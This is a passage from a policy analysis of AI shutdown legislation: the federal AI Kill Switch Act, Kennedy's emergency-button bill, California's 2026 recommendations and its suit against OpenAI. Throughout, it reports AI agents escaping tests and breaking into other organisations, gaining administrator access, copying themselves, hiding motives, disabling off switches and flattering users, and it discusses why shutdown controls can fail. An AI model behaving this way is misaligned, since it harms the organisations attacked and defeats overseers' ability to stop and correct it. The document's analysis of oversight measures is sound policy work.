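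But the definition of loss of control is very broad. When OpenAI's GPT-4o started flattering its users in 2025, one could have described the model as pursuing their approval, a goal OpenAI had not intended. Read literally, the definition would have allowed the government to step in. The company's main protection would then have been the requirement that any order be proportionate. Such an order could hardly have gone beyond restoring the previous version, which OpenAI did anyway.

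The triggers fit human misuse less well. Suppose a terrorist persuades the hypothetical developer's model to help design a pathogen. The model has not sabotaged or concealed anything, and nobody has died. The secretary could argue that the model was pursuing a goal its developer never intended, but "loss of control" is a strange description of a model doing what its user asked. The bill might therefore not have authorised the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because officials were worried about what people would do with the models.

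All four kinds of incident exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Anadolu Agency and Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* both conclude that the exclusion might have covered the Hugging Face attack, because it began as a test. A decent counterargument is that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left that environment by the time they broke into another company. OpenAI could have answered that the agents were still taking part in "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

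Anthropic's models breached three organisations during evaluations too, according to another Anadolu Agency report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The bill may therefore exclude the kind of incident its sponsors use to argue for it. Some exclusion is sensible, because a company should be free to provoke bad behaviour in its laboratory without risking a government order. Congress could limit the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

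### From the order to the appeal

The secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order, but neither could veto it. The order could require the company itself to do anything from blocking one account to shutting down the model, as long as the action was proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the model did), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm to the secretary that it had carried out the order. Early drafts of SB 1047 let a court order a developer to delete the weights. Keeping the weights is better for investigators, who may need to run the model to find out what went wrong, but somebody could still steal them.

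CISA would then have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. This would be much stronger evidence than the sworn statement the Federal Trade Commission accepted from Everalbum. An inspector could confirm that the servers the company had disclosed were no longer running the model, but it would be much harder to confirm that no copy was running anywhere else.

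| Step | Deadline in the bill |
|---|---|
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Company preserves records, notifies users and confirms compliance | As soon as practicable |
| Company asks the secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary answers | 5 days after the request; silence counts as a refusal |
| Company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |
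| Order expires | No deadline |

The reporting deadline is too long for an emergency power, because a company could wait two weeks to tell the government about an incident that required an order on the first day. New York's RAISE Act requires a report within 72 hours, even though it gives no official the power to issue orders. The secretary might learn of an incident sooner from a victim, as the public did from Hugging Face, but if a model evaded its developer's monitoring, there would be no obvious victim to report it.

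A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. If the company used its full 48 hours and the secretary took the full five days, the company would have to comply for a week before it got an answer or the five days ran out without one. The company could also take its case to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. The bill doesn't specify whether the court could suspend the order while considering the case, though federal courts reviewing agency decisions usually can.

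A more serious fault is that the order would have no expiry date. The secretary would have to report the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and no conditions for lifting the order. A company that fixed the problem after the 60-day limit for going to court would depend on the secretary's goodwill to have the order lifted.

### What defiance would cost

A company that violated the act, for example by having no shutdown mechanism, could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. The maximum for violating the emergency provisions, such as by defying an order, would be $20 million a day. The secretary would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either penalty, and would consider factors such as good faith and previous violations.

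Whether a fine of $20 million a day would deter a company depends on the company's size. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its models, the minimum for coverage, the fine would be more than fourteen times its daily revenue of about $1.4 million. For a company that earns $73 billion a year, or $200 million a day, the fine would be a tenth of daily revenue, and obeying the order might cost much more.

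The bill lets the secretary refer a violation to the attorney general instead of relying on fines. The attorney general could then ask a federal court for "appropriate relief", which presumably includes an injunction. Executives who ignored an injunction could be held in contempt of court, which is a stronger threat to a very rich company than a daily fine.

One clause could undo much of this. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose the hypothetical developer receives a shutdown order, tries to obey, finds that its mechanism doesn't work, and takes five days to repair it while the model keeps running. On a literal reading, the developer owes nothing. The 30 days also start only when the company discovers the defect, so a company loses nothing by never testing its mechanism. The drafters were probably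 thinking of minor faults and paperwork. They could fix the clause by excluding emergency orders from it.

### The effect on state laws

The AI Kill Switch Act has no general preemption clause, so SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law would stay in force. A developer might have to report the same incident to several governments on different schedules. The bill would, however, override state public-records laws for confidential information that companies submit to the department.

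A court could still find that a state requirement conflicted with the federal one. If a state judge ordered a developer to delete a model's weights while a federal order required it to preserve them, the developer could not obey both, and the federal order would prevail. A state law that only required a faster shutdown would not conflict, because a company that met the state's deadline would also satisfy the federal law.

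### Kennedy's emergency button

Kennedy said in the Senate that his bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for activating it. In this report's terms, the bill would create a shutdown capability duty without a shutdown order power. Kennedy's worst case was a model that escaped human control through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself, or its successors, more capable.

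Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate act quickly if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, but Kennedy rejected the proposal because he thought another study would cause delay.

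Paul's objection is fair if "advanced" has no clear limit. It is much weaker against the House bill, which would put the duty on companies that earn at least $500 million from a system that cost more than $100 million to develop. A clinic with a prescription tool would have no duty under the bill. It would still have to plan for the tool going offline, but it already has to, since its supplier can withdraw a model for any reason.

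The episode is also weak evidence of how much support a kill switch has in the Senate, because one senator's objection defeats a request for unanimous consent. Kennedy would need a committee's approval or time on the Senate floor to get a vote.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. This criticism applies to both bills, though not equally.

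| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The company, or the secretary of homeland security after a covered incident | The company |
| What stops? | Anything from one account to a whole model | An "advanced" AI model |
| When? | For the company, whenever it chooses; for the secretary, after any of four kinds of incident | When the company chooses |

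The House bill is clear about who decides on a shutdown. Its description of what must stop is adequate for a finished model but poor for training. Its weakest part is the rule for when to shut a model down, because the loss-of-control trigger could cover almost any unwanted behaviour, while the testing exclusion could leave out some of the worst incidents. Kennedy's approach avoids a badly judged government order by leaving the decision to a company that may lose a great deal of money if it stops its model.

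### Objections to a government shutdown power

Some objections to these bills apply to any kill switch, while others apply only to kill switches that the government can order a company to use.

**A switch could help attackers.** Somebody who took over a shutdown mechanism could cut off millions of people with one command. The House bill adds less to this risk than its name suggests because it creates no central switch. An attacker would have to break into each company separately, and anyone with that much access to a company's servers could probably already shut those servers down. A forged order is a more realistic worry, because companies have to act as soon as practicable and the bill doesn't give them a reliable way to check that a message really comes from the department. CISA would probably also collect descriptions of how each large developer's mechanism works. The bill protects these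 from public-records requests, but hackers could still steal them.

**A sudden stop could harm people who depend on the model.** TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* raises this concern for businesses, and it is more serious for hospitals and utilities. The sponsors can reply that the bill allows milder measures, requires companies to notify users, and makes CISA consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure. But CISA has to consider that risk only when it writes the rule on shutdown capability. The section on emergency orders doesn't mention it. That section requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, but doesn't explicitly require weighing the incident against the damage a shutdown would cause. A court might interpret "proportionate" to include that comparison, but it would be safer for Congress to write it into the bill.

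**The legal minimum could become the most that companies do.** A company that meets the federal requirements may see no reason to go further, and its lawyers may advise against promising more. This matters little for the core duty, since a company that can stop all inference has little further to go. The objection is stronger for what the bill leaves out. Companies might treat 15 days as the normal time to report an incident, or skip drills because no rule requires them. Still, the laws of California, New York and Illinois set no minimum for shutdown, so a modest federal one would be an improvement. CISA could also raise it in the annual update.

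**An administration could abuse the power.** A president can fire the secretary of homeland security, and might want to punish an AI company or help its competitor. The bill requires the secretary to identify a specific incident, respond in proportion, report to Congress and defend the order in court if the company sues. These requirements constrain the secretary, but the broad definition of loss of control weakens them, and an order with no expiry date could do great damage before a court ruled.

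Supporters could answer that the government already used export law in June to take two of Anthropic's models offline, with fewer safeguards than this bill would provide. That is a good reason to prefer a dedicated statute. But the bill doesn't limit the government's export powers, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could still use export law again. Foreign customers have a similar worry. The Logic's *U.S. Congress members propose an AI kill switch* notes that the Trump administration has been playing down talk abroad that it holds an AI kill switch, and an express shutdown power would make that harder to deny.

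An order under the House bill would not stop copies running elsewhere, such as one on a thief's computer, and a model might also resist being shut down. Semafor reports that models have been caught trying to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the off switch. According to Axios, researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

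The switch can fail for this reason, which is also a reason to use it early. An order to the developer is nearly useless once a model has copied itself to machines around the world. Before then, the developer may hold every copy, and the trigger for unauthorised access to weights would let the secretary act. But someone would have to notice the access in time, and the bill doesn't require companies to monitor for incidents, only to report them.

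**American companies could fall behind Chinese ones.** The Logic reports that Silicon Valley makes this argument against any slowdown. It applies poorly to a duty to be able to stop a model, because a company that never has to use the mechanism pays only to build and maintain it. An order to stop a model would cost more, but the secretary could issue one only after an incident. The bill would also cover a Chinese developer that met the cost and revenue thresholds, although American officials would have trouble inspecting its servers.

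### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has advanced far. The U.S. House of Representatives record lists the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July. It has yet to clear committee. Lieu said on 6 August that Congress needed to pass it "this year" because advanced models were already hacking other companies. Kennedy's bill has not moved since Paul's objection. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) treated the exchange between the two senators as a sign of wider gridlock in Congress over AI.

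On the day of that exchange, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to legislate before the November elections was almost gone. Semafor reported that only one bill had a chance of passing before 2027, a proposal by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. The senators had not published a draft, but AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on one. Cruz described the bill's subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". His description doesn't mention shutdown and suggests a narrower bill than Lieu's.

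Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone much further with a bill, cited by Klaassen and Frazier, that would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Lieu and Kennedy would let companies build such systems but require a way to turn them off. In a poll that Klaassen and Frazier also cite, half of American adults wanted a pause in development.

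The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any of these bills that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

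## California returns to the idea, September to December 2026

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and in 2025 he signed an AI law without that requirement. On 18 September 2026 he told state agencies to study whether California should require a shutdown mechanism. Two months later they recommended that it should. They also recommended letting state officials order a shutdown without first going to court, a power that SB 1047 did not include. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature turns them into law.

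### The executive order of 18 September

Newsom's executive order told the Government Operations Agency and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services to consult experts and recommend changes to state law by 16 November. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists four changes for them to consider:

1. placing an independent verification organisation inside each frontier AI company to audit and evaluate it regularly;
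2. having such an organisation verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already produce;
3. a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an independent organisation would keep checking;
4. a wider definition of critical safety incidents, to include losses of control like the attack on Hugging Face.

The order imposed no duty on developers. On the kill switch, it only asked experts whether requiring one by law would be technically feasible and effective, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Newsom said a kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", as quoted in ANI's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

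Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes Newsom's change of mind to growing public alarm. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could "kill all humans". The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also cites individuals' apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products. Newsom also had a political reason to act, as he is a likely presidential candidate in 2028.

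Newsom can partly defend the reversal by pointing to his veto message, in which he asked for rules based on evidence of how AI systems behave. By September 2026 he had several real incidents to cite. But he had also objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, and the same objection applies equally to a kill switch for frontier models.

### Who would test the switch

Newsom had signed two laws earlier in September that could supply the outside testers. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state certify independent verification organisations, which review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to address them. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry and independence standards for AI auditors, who assess whether systems comply with state law.

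Neither law requires developers to build a shutdown mechanism. If the legislature added that duty, a verification organisation could test whether the mechanism worked, and an auditor could judge whether it satisfied the statute.

Independent verifiers would not be ready immediately. Under the executive order, the Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027. If a law required an independently verified shutdown switch from January 2027, developers might go months without anyone certified to verify it. The legislature could avoid this by requiring the switch first and the verification later.

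Ensuring that the testers are independent is harder. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies to keep getting work, according to CalMatters. That pressure could weaken shutdown tests in particular, because a live test interrupts the developer's service and an auditor hoping for another contract might settle for a tabletop exercise.

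The agencies recommended that California license verification organisations and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. They also suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, so that developers would no longer choose who tests them.

### Demonstrating a shutdown

The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it in Washington two days later. Four outside experts advised on it: Alondra Nelson, who once ran the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor; Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment and legal design at Johns Hopkins; and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer.

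The report recommends that developers of large AI systems show they can shut down their models in an emergency. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says they would do so through "verified risk-containment protocols".

*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, describes these protocols in more detail. Developers would prepare them with their cloud providers. The protocols would cover stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access to a model. Independent technical bodies would test them periodically, partly to check that a model cannot resist a shutdown or copy its components to other servers.

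This would fill some of SB 1047's gaps. A protocol prepared with the cloud companies would presumably cover the copies on their platforms, whether or not the developer "controlled" them. The periodic tests would serve as the drills SB 1047 never required.

Tests can't settle whether a model will resist, however, because a successful shutdown drill shows only that it didn't resist on that occasion. According to Al Bayan, the report also acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable. The hypothetical developer's open-weight model would remain largely out of reach, as it was under SB 1047.

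Developers would also have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours, or within 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. SB 53 usually allows 15 days. Verification organisations would give state regulators their findings without the kind of redactions SB 53 allows in published frameworks.

### An order that takes effect before a hearing

Under the proposal, the developer would have primary responsibility for containing its model, and the state would intervene only in exceptional cases. CalMatters describes the power as applying when companies refuse to act, while Al Bayan says it also applies when they are unable to. The difference matters when a shutdown mechanism fails or attackers lock a developer out of its systems. An order to the developer would then accomplish little, and officials would need the power to give the same order to the cloud company.

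According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which credits Anadolu Agency, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model, to order a shutdown. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it temporarily.

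| | SB 1047 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability duty | Be able to stop everything the developer controls | Demonstrate a shutdown, with independent testing |
| Who could order a stop | A judge, if the attorney general sued | State officials |
| Grounds | A violation of the act and a threat of irreparable injury | An imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control |
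| While the case is in court | The model runs until a judge intervenes | The model stays off unless a judge intervenes |
| How much must stop | Whatever the judge thought necessary | The least that would remove the threat |
| When the order ends | When the court decides | When the imminent danger has passed |
| Afterwards | No special review | The Office of Emergency Services investigates and updates its guidance |

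SB 1047 would have left a dangerous model running while the attorney general tried to persuade a judge. The proposal would instead keep the model off while the developer made its case. That makes sense when a model could do terrible damage within hours, but if officials were wrong, the developer and its customers would be harmed until a judge corrected the mistake.

The grounds for an order also don't depend on whether the developer has broken the law. A careful developer could receive an order because somebody had found a dangerous new use for its model. Ignoring a safety framework would not be enough to trigger one if no catastrophe was close.

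These grounds fit human misuse better than those in the AI Kill Switch Act do. If a terrorist were using a model to design a pathogen, California officials could cite the catastrophic threat without having to call the misuse a loss of control.

The second ground needs a careful definition. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition is too broad, while SB 53's requires death or injury, so an emergency order based on a similar one would come too late. A California bill would also have to specify whether the loss of control must be imminent. If not, officials might use a long record of escapes from tests to justify an order, even if nothing was going wrong at the time.

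The rule on least restrictive measures should prevent some overreaction. If the hypothetical developer's internal agents started attacking another company, officials might only need to revoke the agents' passwords, and customers could keep using the model. But officials may not know at first which measure will be enough. The attack will continue if they choose too mild a measure, but if they stop everything, the developer may tell a judge that revoking passwords would have worked. A good statute would have the judge consider what officials knew when they acted.

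An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have no expiry date, so California's rule for lifting orders is an improvement. The rule would work better if the developer could demand a decision once it had fixed the problem, because officials who had just stopped a dangerous model would have little reason to hurry. The later investigation is useful too, provided that the Office of Emergency Services doesn't also issue the orders and end up investigating its own decision.

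The report also recommends giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, which could restrict or stop work on a model before there was a finished one to shut down. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI research.

### Emergency powers that California already has

UA.News correctly notes that California doesn't currently have the authority to shut down AI models immediately "under the proposed framework", since no state law sets up such a procedure. But the governor has broad emergency powers, and the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction under older laws. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom either to call a special session of the legislature or to use existing authorities to act on the recommendations, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra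 Pledges January Action* (2026).

The California Emergency Services Act lets the governor proclaim a state of emergency when people and property face disaster or extreme peril on a scale that local governments can't handle alone. The act lists cyberterrorism as a possible cause and allows for causes it doesn't list. During the emergency, the governor can issue orders with the force of law and exercise the state's police power, which is its general authority to protect health and safety. Newsom relied on the act in March 2020 when he ordered Californians to stay at home during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the order closed many businesses.

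A governor could try the same approach against a model that was attacking hospitals or the electricity grid, and a court would probably take the case seriously. The case would be weaker if the model had only behaved alarmingly in tests, because it would be harder to show that the state already faced extreme peril. The developer could also argue that legislators had considered shutdown laws for years without giving the governor this power.

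The penalty for disobedience is also small. Violating an emergency order is a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in jail. The fine is negligible for a large AI company, though the risk of jail might worry its executives.

The attorney general has slower tools with a longer record in court. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) quoted Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying that all consumer protection, antitrust and criminal laws apply to AI companies. Two civil laws are the most useful for stopping a model:

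- **Public nuisance.** This is roughly anything that harms the health of a considerable number of people or interferes with their use of property. A court can order whoever is responsible to stop it.
- **Unfair competition.** This law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and expressly allows injunctions. An attorney general who shows that the state will probably win can therefore ask the judge to presume that the public would be harmed without one.

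California courts have applied nuisance law to dangerous products before. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older houses because they had promoted it while knowing the danger. The case helps the state's argument that a company can create a nuisance by developing something dangerous. But the ruling came 17 years after the case began, which would be much too slow in an emergency.

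### The suit against OpenAI

Bonta used both laws on 16 November, when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes it as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about how safely it tests its models and of creating a nuisance by disrupting organisations and services in California.

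According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* also reports an allegation that some agents gained administrator access to critical parts of OpenAI's own systems. If that is true, an agent with such access might be able to restart a model after engineers had stopped it.

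OpenAI told NPR that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents. A shared problem is a good argument for a law that covers the whole industry, but a poor defence to a claim that OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate.

Bonta said he wanted the court to make OpenAI stop breaking the law, ensure that its testing and development are safe, and pay for its violations. He did not say he was asking the court to order a model shut down. An order to make testing safe could still halt some of OpenAI's work, because the company would have to pause any test it couldn't contain.

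The court would have to decide what counts as safe. In 2025 Bonta said of ChatGPT's protections for children, "We leave it to them for the how", but an injunction has to be specific enough for the company to know what it forbids. A court might require OpenAI to monitor its agents continuously and stop a test when an agent reaches an outside computer. A general order to develop models safely would be harder to enforce.

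The suit also shows the limits of litigation in an emergency. Bonta sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and he accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigation in the meantime. He could have asked for a temporary restraining order sooner, but he would still have needed evidence of what had happened and what was likely to happen next.

Nagle (2026), in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, reports that four nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to freeze frontier AI development. A judge will probably find a freeze harder to grant than an order about specific tests at one company with a documented record of escapes.

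### What the US Constitution would allow

A developer that received a state order could also challenge the law behind it. The Constitution usually entitles a company to notice and a hearing before a state deprives it of property, but the Supreme Court has long allowed exceptions in emergencies. In 1908 it let Chicago officials seize and destroy food they considered rotten without first giving the owner a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), it upheld a federal law that let officials halt mining immediately when it endangered the public. The Court emphasised that the law set specific standards and gave mine operators a prompt way to seek relief.

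The proposed order would work in much the same way. It would probably satisfy due process if courts reviewed it quickly and the legislature defined the grounds clearly. Defining the grounds may be harder, because an inspector can look at an unstable mine, while experts may disagree about whether anyone is losing control of a model. The developer would also need to see enough of the evidence to respond to it. In June, the federal government gave no details when it told Anthropic that foreign military intelligence might obtain the company's models.

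A developer could argue under the First Amendment that shutting down a model restricts the developer's speech or that of its users. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In May 2025, in a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at an early stage that a chatbot's answers were speech.

Two older cases about nuisance laws suggest how a court might approach a shutdown. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges close a newspaper because of what it printed. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), it let New York close a bookshop for prostitution on the premises, because the closure had nothing to do with the books.

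An order to stop a model from breaking into computers looks like the bookshop case, while an order to stop it from explaining how to make a pathogen looks more like the newspaper case. A pathogen is far more dangerous than a newspaper libel, though. The rule on least restrictive measures would help California here, because blocking the dangerous answers would restrict less speech than stopping the whole model.

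**Preemption.** In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order directs the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considers "onerous". It doesn't itself invalidate any state law, as Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) explains. The Justice Department's task force had filed no suits by March. In *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), California Governor Newsom accused Trump and his AI adviser, David Sacks, of "running a con".

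The federal order focuses on state laws that make models alter truthful answers or make companies disclose information. A shutdown order does neither, so California's reporting rules would be a more natural target for that part of the federal order. However, the Justice Department may use any legal ground it considers appropriate.

Congress could override a California shutdown law by passing a statute. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* notes that an earlier attempt at a moratorium on state AI regulation failed. Without such a statute, a developer would need to find a narrower conflict with federal law. The clearest example is the hypothetical developer's model copy at the defence agency, because a state cannot regulate the federal government directly. SB 1047 and SB 53 both made exceptions for conflicting federal contracts, and a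 new bill would need one too.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that Congress should take over the regulation of frontier model development. thezvi, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, quotes him as saying that it is "clearly interstate commerce and merits a preemptive federal law". Ball said this months before California's recommendations came out. He makes a strong case for a federal law, but California is free to act until Congress passes one.

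**Effects outside California.** According to Newsom's executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are Californian. If the state stopped a San Francisco company's model, a hospital in Ohio that used it would lose it too, although nobody in Ohio had voted for the officials responsible. California could answer that a catastrophe caused by the company would also harm people in other states.

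The Constitution limits how much states can burden interstate commerce, but a state law isn't automatically invalid because it affects other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, though most of the affected farms were in other states. A developer could still argue that the burden on other states clearly exceeded the benefit to California. That argument would be hard to win during a real emergency but much easier after a false alarm.

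California's power would be weaker against a developer that trained and ran its model elsewhere. Officials could probably order that company to stop serving Californians. That would help if the danger came from users in California, but it would not stop agents on servers in another state from attacking a Californian power company. The state might claim authority over an attack on its residents, but it would need a court in the developer's state to enforce an order if the developer had no staff or property in California.

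### Responses, and the wait for a bill

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra told CalMatters that he would work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Newsroom America reports praise from several safety groups but includes no critics, probably because its article draws on two releases from the governor's office. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had considered the federal government's June order legally shaky, welcomed the report's detailed guidance on shutdown powers.

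Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, helped lead the expert group that Newsom set up after the 2024 veto. He said the company was encouraged by the attention to issues such as independent evaluation of models. CalMatters reports no comment from him on the shutdown power.

Trump has called demands to slow AI development a "conspiracy", according to Jefferson Public Radio, so his administration is unlikely to give the recommendations much support. The report is also limited to catastrophic risks, CalMatters notes, and leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. The report argues that licensed auditors could later test models for those harms too.

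The recommendations were not yet in a bill in November because legislators cannot introduce new bills until they return to Sacramento on 7 December. In September, Newsom raised the possibility of a special session on AI, and in November Saxena reported that he wanted action on AI safety bills within 30 days.

Newsom's term ends on 4 January 2027. In a regular session, the state constitution normally prevents a committee from hearing a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, which would be 7 January for a bill introduced on the first day of the session. Newsom could sign a shutdown law only if legislators passed it in a special session or three-quarters of each house voted to waive the wait. Otherwise, Becerra will decide whether to sign one.

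Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won election to the U.S. House of Representatives in November, so he won't be in Sacramento to guide the bill. He has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation in the House. An ordinary shutdown bill passed by California's legislature in 2027 would usually take effect on 1 January 2028. To take effect sooner, it would have to pass as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house.
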